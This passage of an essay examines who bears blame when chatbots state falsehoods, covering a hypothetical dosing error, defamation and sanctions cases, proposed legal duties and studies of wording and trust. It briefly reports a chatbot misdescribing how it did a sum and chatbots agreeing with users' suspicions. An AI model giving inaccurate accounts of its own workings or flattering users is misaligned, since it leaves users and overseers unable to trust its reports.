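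The doctor's share of the responsibility depends on how realistic it was for her to check the answer. If the hospital had trained her to look up every dose and the formulary was one click away, she was careless. If managers had introduced the chatbot so that staff could stop using the formulary, she did roughly what they wanted. Unlike the students in Flenady and Sparrow's argument, she had the training to assess the answer, but the mention of hospital guidelines gave her reason to think someone had already checked it.

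Whether anyone in this story has a vice is a separate question. One invented dose doesn't prove that the model has a lasting tendency to make up doses, though the test results might, and one missed check doesn't make the doctor a careless person. If the hospital bought the chatbot without asking about errors, ignored complaints from nurses and took no action after an earlier mistake, that pattern would be evidence of an institutional vice, even if every manager was otherwise conscientious.

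An incident report that says only that "the AI hallucinated a dose" or "the AI bullshitted" gives the hospital nothing to change. It would be more useful to write "We let the chatbot answer questions about doses without access to our formulary", which describes a decision that somebody made and can reverse. The chatbot will probably apologise if the doctor tells it what happened, but the child's parents need an apology from the hospital, which can tell them what it did wrong, compensate them and connect the chatbot to the formulary before another child needs the drug.

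## How do courts assign fault for a chatbot's false statements?

In the hospital example, blame depended on what each party knew and could have prevented. Courts ask similar questions about real chatbots. So far they have held companies responsible in some cases, users in others and sometimes nobody, but no court seems to have held a chatbot liable. Judges have mostly relied on two old legal ideas, negligence and reckless disregard for the truth. Both resemble vice labels because each describes caring too little about whether something is true.

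Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person or company in the same position would have done, so it doesn't need to know what anyone was thinking.

Reckless disregard concerns what a defendant was thinking. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials who sue for defamation over their official conduct must prove "actual malice", and in 1967 it extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It doesn't require spite. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence.

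Reckless disregard is narrower than Frankfurt's indifference to truth. In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. Frankfurt's bullshitter may have had no doubts because he never considered the question. But courts can infer doubt from the circumstances, for instance when the speaker made the story up or when only a reckless person would have repeated it.

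### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline didn't accept applications after travel. When Moffatt complained and sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada wouldn't refund the difference.

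Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

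The chatbot's answer also linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

Rivers didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was indifferent to the truth, or even how it worked. Moffatt used it shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies to any company that answers customers through a machine. That reasoning is harder to apply when the false statement is about someone who isn't a customer.

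### Lawyers and invented cases

Roberto Mata's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented when they opposed the airline Avianca's attempt to have his personal injury case dismissed. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Judge Kevin Castel penalised the lawyers and their firm. Nobody had sued OpenAI. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a duty to check what they file.

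Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find "subjective bad faith" rather than just carelessness. Bad faith can include consciously avoiding a fact that one suspects. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had looked for the full text of one decision, "Varghese", and failed to find it. He and his colleague Peter LoDuca still stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers said they couldn't locate them and the court ordered copies. Castel wrote that poor research alone would have been unreasonable, but that Schwartz knew the cases probably didn't exist and avoided confirming it.

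LoDuca's conduct was closer to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. He signed the document without reading any of the cases, and testified that he "was basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. Castel held that an inadequate check might have been only unreasonable, but filing the document after no check at all was bad faith. So a lawyer who doesn't ask whether his citations are real can't escape blame by saying he had no doubts about them.

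Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He didn't order an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". He wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

Penalties haven't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that a federal judge in Georgia had fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to pay almost $6,500 of the other side's costs. Some invented cases have also got past judges. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a June 2026 appeal in Georgia over an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted and the trial judge had signed. The appeal court called the practice "regrettable". A judge who signs such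 an order shares responsibility with the person who typed the question.

### The radio host and the warnings

Walters v. OpenAI was about damage to a third person's reputation. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. When he gave it a link, it first said it couldn't open the document. After several more tries, it wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the summary was false.

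Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, on three independent grounds. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the link, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. She also found no evidence of negligence or actual malice. Finally, Walters had admitted he suffered no harm.

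Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes make things up. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability for every error however careful the company was, and that an AI developer could then hardly operate a language model at all. She was right that foreseeing errors doesn't prove negligence, since newspapers and hospitals foresee them too. But a company that foresees errors still has to take reasonable precautions. Walters offered no evidence of what those would be, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output.

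In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman draws only limited lessons from the case because it was so weak. He points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard. Smaller companies might not. A standard based on industry practice is also a poor test of whether the whole industry is careless.

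### What a warning changes

The warnings helped OpenAI because they affected what a reasonable reader would believe and were evidence that the company had taken care. The first effect moved responsibility for checking to Riehl, who had checked. It didn't make him liable to Walters, so nobody was held responsible for the false accusation.

This is fair enough when the only reader disbelieves the statement and it does no harm. It would be much less fair if a landlord read a similar accusation, believed it and turned down a tenant. The tenant would not have seen the warning or agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, and warning the landlord that some statements are false wouldn't repair the tenant's reputation if the landlord still believed the tenant was a thief.

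Courts should also give a specific warning much more weight than a general one. ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open the link gave Riehl a specific reason to distrust the summary that followed. A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Goldman observes that if general notices are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing such cases.

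Tedone (2026), a reputation lawyer, suggests in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that warnings may become less effective as people come to trust AI and rely on it at work. A reasonable user of an accurate chatbot might well believe it despite the warnings. Tedone thinks Walters's claim could also fail in England, but perhaps for different reasons. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader doesn't believe the statement.

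### Whose state of mind?

The responsibility gap also arises in law. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentence about Walters or knew that ChatGPT had produced it. If actual malice required someone to doubt that exact sentence before it appeared, a company could almost never be at fault under that standard for what its chatbot says.

Statistics about a chatbot's errors don't easily show that a company had reason to doubt a particular statement. If a company knows that 1% of its chatbot's statements about named people are false, it should expect 10,000 false statements in a million, but it still has good reason to think that any particular one is true. If its tests show that 60% of the chatbot's summaries are false when the chatbot can't open the document, however, the company has reason to doubt every summary of that kind. Such test results might have helped Walters, who presented no evidence that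 anyone at OpenAI could have known that the summary ChatGPT gave Riehl would probably be false.

A company can also learn from a complaint that its chatbot is making false statements about someone. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools invented, including accusations of rape and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. He had complained publicly about Google's chatbot Bard in 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements date from 14 August onwards. The court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026 (Adams, 2026).

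Meghan Adams, the Delaware judge, followed the rule that when the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must eventually "bring home" actual malice to the people responsible for the publication. It isn't enough that the organisation as a whole had the information. Those people are harder to identify for a chatbot's answer than for a newspaper article, which has reporters and editors. Google objected that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams replied that creating and managing AI tools is "certainly a team effort" and that the legal department might include the responsible people.

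How much the letters prove will depend on their contents, which Adams didn't know. If Starbuck reported a false accusation of rape and Google's chatbot kept repeating it, the people who read the letter had reason to doubt the later statements. A letter about one accusation is weaker evidence about a different one the chatbot made up later, though Google might still have learned from the letter that its tools made up crimes about him.

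Starbuck also relies on what the chatbot said about itself. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accused of constantly making things up. Adams let the allegations stand because nobody had yet gathered evidence about what information the system could have about its own design. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls the theory "sensational," a word taken from Adams. The chatbot's statements are weak evidence without company records to support them. Chatbots can misdescribe how they work, as Claude did when it described doing a sum by a method it hadn't used, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may well confirm whatever the user suspects.

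The ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed Starbuck. Delaware allows a case to continue if success is merely possible, and Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams also declined to rule on Google's warnings, because she had no evidence of their wording or who had seen them. She distinguished Walters, where the judge there had considered warnings after both sides exchanged evidence.

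### The law in late 2026

No American court seems to have ordered an AI company to pay damages for a chatbot's defamatory statement after a trial. Starbuck had also sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and he then advised Meta on AI bias. Other companies can learn from a settlement what a dispute may cost, but it sets no legal rule. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has also sued Google over an AI-generated search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the solar company.

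Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, usually protects American websites from liability for content that someone else provided, such as users' posts. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, covers why this protection doesn't extend to content that a company's own AI generates. The argument is strongest when the model invents an accusation, because no outside author provided it.

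A Munich court reached a similar conclusion under German law in June 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). If the ruling stands, Google can't defend an invented claim by arguing that it only helps people find what others have written.

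Legislators have also considered whether an AI system can itself be held liable. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took care or that someone else was partly at fault. Delaware officials, by contrast, plan to create a new kind of legal entity that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Victims could sue such a firm, but that would help them only if it had money or insurance.

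### Did the choice of words matter?

These rulings all depended on whose statement it was and how much care people had taken, not on whether the chatbot had hallucinated, lied or bullshitted. Rivers rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity, and the Munich court rejected the comparison with ordinary search results. Either description would have moved responsibility away from the company.

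Google used the term "hallucination" to defend itself outside court. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023". That made the problem sound like an old malfunction, although every statement Starbuck is suing over dates from 2025.

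In Mata, Schwartz told the court in May 2023 that ChatGPT had assured him its cases were reliable. In June, he said that the same answers had confirmed his suspicion that it was responding "without regard for the truth", a description very close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. This hurt him, because Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith. If Schwartz did have that suspicion, he had even less excuse for staying silent about the cases.

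The bullshit label could help AI companies in court. Cason ruled for OpenAI partly because Riehl already knew that ChatGPT produced fiction. If everyone regarded chatbots as bullshitters, a company could argue that no reasonable reader takes a chatbot's statements as fact. Critics who use the label to hold companies responsible presumably don't want that result.

### Careless speech

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different term, "careless speech", in their 2024 article *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* It refers to plausible, confident answers from a model that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Their main concern is damage that builds up over time. A slightly wrong account of a historical event may not hurt anyone enough to justify a lawsuit, but millions of such answers could damage science,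 education and shared knowledge.

Defamation law can't deal with careless speech in general, because it protects particular people's reputations. Wachter and colleagues looked for a broader duty in European law and found only limited, sector-specific ones. They propose a legal duty on the providers of language models to reduce careless speech and align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. As precedents, they draw on the duties of scientists, teachers and librarians, and on a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them.

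One objection to the duty is that somebody would have to decide what is true. That is easy for a train fare but not for the causes of a war, and a government could use the duty to punish answers it dislikes. Open procedures would help, but a majority can be wrong, so a model whose facts were settled by vote might be no more truthful. The duty would also face constitutional problems in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that false statements don't lose free-speech protection merely because they are false.

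Cason's worry about strict liability also applies here. No current model is always right, so a duty never to make false statements would ban them all. Companies might also protect themselves by having models refuse more questions, and users would then lose some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues found with GPT-5 that abstaining when in doubt can prevent many errors while losing far fewer correct answers. That seems worthwhile for medical questions, but perhaps not for brainstorming café names.

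A duty of care would meet these objections better than a duty to be right. A regulator could require companies to test how often their models invent facts, publish the results, correct reported errors and have models express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. The regulator would not have to settle disputed questions, and the duty would apply even when no single victim had a reason to sue. "Careless" describes a breach of this duty well, because a company can be careless even if its model has no mind.

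European law hasn't gone that far. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive that covers software. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it might help the child in the hospital example, but it wouldn't have helped Moffatt or Walters.

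## Does human wording change whom people blame and how much they trust a model?

Courts have paid little attention to whether a chatbot hallucinated, lied or bullshitted, but people who argue over these words usually assume that they affect ordinary readers. Brookings warns that headlines saying AI systems "lie" or "scheme" can obscure who is responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that companies might escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but notes that the effects of human-like wording still need controlled and long-term research. Critics also fear that human terms make people trust models too much. Hicks and colleagues hope that the word "bullshit" will make people warier and turn their attention to the models' makers.

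In experiments so far, changing only the wording has had little effect on average, while changing what people believe about a system has had somewhat more. Nobody seems to have tested the word "bullshit".

### Blaming a machine that seems to have a mind

The usual theory is that human wording makes people see a mind in a machine and then blame the machine instead of its makers. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested both steps. In a survey, 180 people read about harms based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to plan, feel emotions and so on, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3.

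A survey can't show whether seeing a mind in an AI leads people to blame it, since people who already blame an AI may credit it with more of a mind. Joo therefore ran an experiment with 163 people that varied how human the AI seemed. In one scenario, an AI decided who got COVID-19 vaccines first. Some participants read that it was a plain program, and others that it was Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Such details raised ratings of the AI's mind from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, and increased blame for the AI by about 0.7 points on another seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.2). They didn't significantly change blame for anyone else, or how much people trusted the AI.

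The company did benefit in a smaller experiment, in which 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. People blamed the AI more and the company less when Joo called the AI Tony and described it as a guitar-playing "fun-loving guy" who could make intentional decisions. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation. Joo used one-tailed tests (p = 0.04 and 0.045), which count only differences in the predicted direction. Neither result would have been significant at the 5% level with the more usual two-tailed tests.

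The way participants recorded their judgments may explain why the company benefited here and in the survey but not in the vaccine experiment. In the first two, the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so the AI's share could rise only if someone else's fell. If someone gives the company 6 points of blame, the programmer 4 and the AI 2, the company has half the total. If they then raise the AI to 4 points, the company's share falls to 43%, although they blame the company as much as before. Joo recognises that the results depend on the measure and advises caution. Even when the AI seemed most human, people blamed it less than they blamed the company.

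Other studies also give mixed evidence on whether blame moves from people to machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that when people blamed the machine more, they blamed the human less, and vice versa. But in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the stories led participants to blame the human user less, while their judgments of the AI stayed about the same. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) examined the reasons people gave for their judgments. Those who stressed the AI's own agency blamed its developers more, while those who rejected the idea of blaming machines tended to blame developers less. Perhaps people see a machine that acts by itself as a product that somebody should have controlled.

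These results suggest that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to divide. Someone who is angry at a chatbot may also be angry at the company that released it.

### Changing only the words

Joo's participants learned that the AI had a dog or a hobby, but a journalist who writes that ChatGPT lied gives no such details. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to describe the same event in different words.

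Human wording probably has some effect, because grammar can change how much we blame people. In a 2010 experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, participants read about a woman who reached for a napkin in a restaurant. Those who read that "she toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than those who read that "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated the result.

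*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) applied the idea to a chatbot. The researchers told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and led to one death. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a home cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., which a company had designed. Students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100:

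| Party | Average when the AI was the agent | Average when the AI was an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages barely differ, but the paper reports an effect once its analysis accounts for experience with AI. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when the text described it as an agent (p = 0.032 for the interaction), while experienced students didn't. In the same analysis, the agent version reduced blame for the company, and did so more among experienced students, although the researchers had expected beginners to be more affected.

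This is weak evidence that wording changes whom people blame. The researchers had good reason not to rely on averages, because the ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, but a result that appears only in a particular statistical model needs replication in a larger sample. The two versions also differed in more than grammar, since only one called the advice an error. Both mentioned that families were preparing to sue the company, which may have led students to blame it regardless of the wording. In a dissertation, Petersen (2025) likewise found that describing AI as an agent can make people hold it more responsible, for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

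A much larger experiment found little effect from human-like wording. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into human-like and plain versions. For example, the human-like version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain one mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a customer's wasted trip after a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who instead read alarming articles about the dangers of AI.

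Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike a non-significant result, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of data. When the researchers combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on how much responsibility people assigned to any party. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility but was inconclusive about the AI's and the user's. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that human wording protects developers from blame, at least after one reading, but it doesn't settle whether such wording makes people blame the model more.

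The study included alarming articles to check that reading could change people's views in a single session. These articles strongly changed views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, but the evidence favoured no change in views of the developer's or the user's responsibility. Either views about responsibility are hard to change, or ranking three parties is too coarse a measure to detect a change. For example, a reader who ranks the developer first, the user second and the AI third could blame the AI twice as much without changing her ranking.

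The articles were also neutral explanations of the technology. Saying that a model lied to someone is an accusation, unlike saying that it "thinks". *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) tested a related step in the theory by giving 529 people news stories with either human-like or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor had no effect on how much of a mind they saw in language models. If ordinary wording doesn't make people see more mind in a model, it can't shift blame by that route.

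Explicit claims about a model's mind can change what people believe about it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed some participants five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed others no video. All 470 participants rated models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the researchers found the same result nine months later with 604 people. Viewers of the companion video heard an argument that models could be genuine social partners, so the video's effect came from its content and not just from its choice of verbs.

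### Where blame for the AI ends up

Many people blame AI systems without being encouraged to. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, argue that thought experiments alone can't settle when we should blame artificial agents. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite an experiment in which people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally, and then ask what happens to blame for an AI when the law doesn't recognise the AI as a party.

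Their 199 participants acted as jurors in cases involving generative AI, including one in which a system deleted a business's data. Each juror divided the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. This was only weakly correlated with how much of a mind they saw in AI systems (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for the capacity to feel), and both correlations were compatible with zero. However, the questions about mind concerned the AI that jurors used in daily life, and jurors may have thought differently about the system in the case.

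The researchers then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One juror had given 10% to the victim of a leaked manuscript, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the deployer had absorbed the AI's share, it would have had 55%. Where the law simply deducts the victim's share from the compensation, a victim with $100,000 in damages would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

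In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least some of that blame to the victim or the user. This figure is high partly because it counts jurors who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. In 27% of the judgments, the victim or the user gained more than proportional scaling would explain. Some jurors may also have simply changed their minds, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

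Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording of their cases, so their study can't show whether "the AI hallucinated" would have increased blame for the AI. But their results complicate the fear that blaming machines lets companies escape responsibility. If jurors blame the AI and then learn that it can't pay, the person it harmed may bear the cost.

The jurors also considered who could have prevented the harm. Before dividing the fault, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When they thought one party had more of that duty and ability than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the same shares had been assigned at random. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) likewise found that blame for an AI's bad advice depended on each party's perceived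 duty and ability to prevent the outcome. Mentioning that a company skipped its safety tests may therefore have more effect on whom readers blame than the choice between "hallucinated" and "bullshitted".

Little evidence shows that human wording shifts blame from the makers of language models to the models themselves. Giving an AI a human biography can increase blame for the AI, but the evidence that companies are then blamed less comes mainly from studies in which blame had to add up to 100%.

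### Trust in "algorithms" and "artificial intelligence"

The cleanest experiments on trust change only a system's name. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people about one of ten terms each, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". People saw "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in how human-like a system seemed and 44% of the variation in how familiar it seemed. But the term had no significant effect on whether people thought the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

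Langer and colleagues then told 622 other people about a workplace decision made by either a manager or a system given one of six names. The decision was either which machine part an employee should check or how well an employee had handled customer calls. Participants rated how much they trusted the decision on a seven-point scale.

Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". The researchers describe this as an overall difference, but it strictly applies only to the evaluation of calls, because of how they set up the regression. When the task was assigning maintenance work, participants trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least. So the name affects how much people say they trust a system, but the effect depends on the task. It also doesn't fit the idea that human-sounding terms raise trust, since "artificial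 intelligence" sounded more human than most of the other terms and participants trusted it less than several of them.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied whole descriptions instead of names. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two health apps, and wrote a human-like and a mechanical description of each product. In every pair the 954 participants saw, one product had its human-like description and the other had its mechanical one. Some participants chose which product they would trust more for themselves, some chose which would work better for its users, and some answered both questions.

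When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%, and the figure for the other question was also 51%. With so many choices, a large average effect is unlikely, but preferences varied by product. People leaned towards the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but in one of the two rounds they preferred mechanical descriptions of drones.

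Participants had to choose one of the two products, and some wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the lesser evil. The experiment can therefore rule out that human-like language gives a product much of an advantage over a mechanically described rival, but not that it raises or lowers trust in AI products in general. The products were also fictional, so participants never used them.

The belief that human terms raise trust may come partly from studies of design. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people interact with a simulated language model that responded either in text alone or in both text and speech. A voice is part of the product and users hear it every time, so a finding about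 voices doesn't show how people respond to a journalist's wording, such as a newspaper report that a model hallucinated.

The same word may also raise trust in one way and lower it in another. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing intelligence to a model from attributing experience, such as emotions or consciousness. Someone who reads that a chatbot lied might come to think it cleverer but less honest, so their overall trust could stay the same.

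### Relying on the right answers

Most of these studies measured how much people say they trust a model. Reliance is how people act, for example whether they adopt a chatbot's answer or look it up. It is well placed if they adopt right answers and reject wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warm and neutral chatbots, separately recorded each person's general trust in chatbots, whether they chose the same answer as the chatbot, and whether that answer was correct.

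To see why the distinction matters, suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Three groups of people use it after reading different descriptions. The numbers are invented:

| Effect of the description | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trust nearly everything | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| People become suspicious of everything | 48 | 12 | 56 |
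| People become suspicious of doubtful answers | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The suspicious group relies on the chatbot much less than the trusting group and would probably report less trust. It also makes worse decisions, because it rejects far more right answers than wrong ones. Someone who saw only the survey results might therefore wrongly conclude that the description had worked. Only the last group relies on the chatbot where it should, and a question about trust alone might not distinguish that group from the others.

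The best evidence about reliance comes from the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, in which 604 people looked for factual information with a language model's help. Those who had watched the video about models as machines were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This is closer to well-placed reliance than a general loss of trust would be, but a consistent answer can still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people noticed inconsistencies much more readily than errors. The machine video also explained how models generate text, so it may have taught viewers what to look for, which a single word can't do.

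People react differently to seeing a model's errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that meeting hallucinations hadn't changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who lost trust had apparently not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. Others were already sceptical and said they wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for important questions, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily a mistake. The survey didn't observe how people used later answers, so it can't show which group reacted sensibly.

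Researchers have therefore not shown that human terms make people trust chatbots too much, and the claim is doubtful for the other systems they have tested. The name given to a workplace decision system can raise or lower how much people say they trust it. Explaining how language models work can change how much people rely on at least one kind of bad answer.

### The same mistake in different words

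No published experiment seems to have compared "error", "hallucination", "confabulation", "lie" and "bullshit" as descriptions of the same mistake. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) cites a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication", while others argued for "confabulation". *Confabulation* (2024) reports that people prefer "confabulation" because it doesn't imply perception, is more considerate of those with mental illness, and better signals a lack of malicious intent. Whether it signals this to ordinary readers is an empirical question, and many may not know the word.

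An experiment could use a case like Air Canada's, in which a chatbot gives a customer the wrong rule about refunds. All participants would read the same story, except that the chatbot "made an error", "hallucinated", "confabulated", "lied" or "bullshitted", depending on their group. Two more groups would help to interpret the effect of "bullshitted". One would read that word along with Frankfurt's definition, because most people use "bullshit" simply to mean nonsense. The other would read that the chatbot "gave a crap answer", which is just as rude but doesn't imply indifference to truth. If "crap" and "bullshit" had the same effect, Frankfurt's concept would have contributed nothing to it.

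The experimenters should also vary the subject of the sentence. Half the participants would read that the chatbot did it, and half that the airline had put a chatbot on its website that did it. Otherwise they could miss an effect of naming the company.

Participants would rate how much blame the model, the developer, the airline and the customer each deserve, on separate scales that need not sum to a fixed total, and would say separately who should pay. They would then use a real chatbot to answer factual questions, some of which it gets wrong, with a search engine one click away. The experimenters would record stated trust, which answers participants checked, and how often they accepted right and wrong ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that small effects may build up with repeated exposure, so some participants should read similar stories for several weeks before the final test.

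The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, about the size of Joo's effect on the company, an experiment needs roughly 130 people in each group. To detect a difference of 0.2, it needs about 400 in each group. Seven wordings would require about 2,800 people, and more if the experiment compared every pair of words or tested each wording with each subject.

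Hicks and colleagues would be right about blame if "bullshitted" led people to blame the developer or the airline more than "hallucinated" did. That effect is plausible, because in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), many people who thought a chatbot was manipulating its users held the company responsible for designing it that way, though others blamed the model or themselves. "Lied" might have the same effect, even though most philosophers think it describes chatbots less accurately. Hicks and colleagues would be right about trust only if reading "bullshitted" reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers much more than their acceptance of right ones. If it reduced both about equally, people would be warier but no better at deciding which answers to check.

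## Should a system called a bullshitter be treated as an authority?

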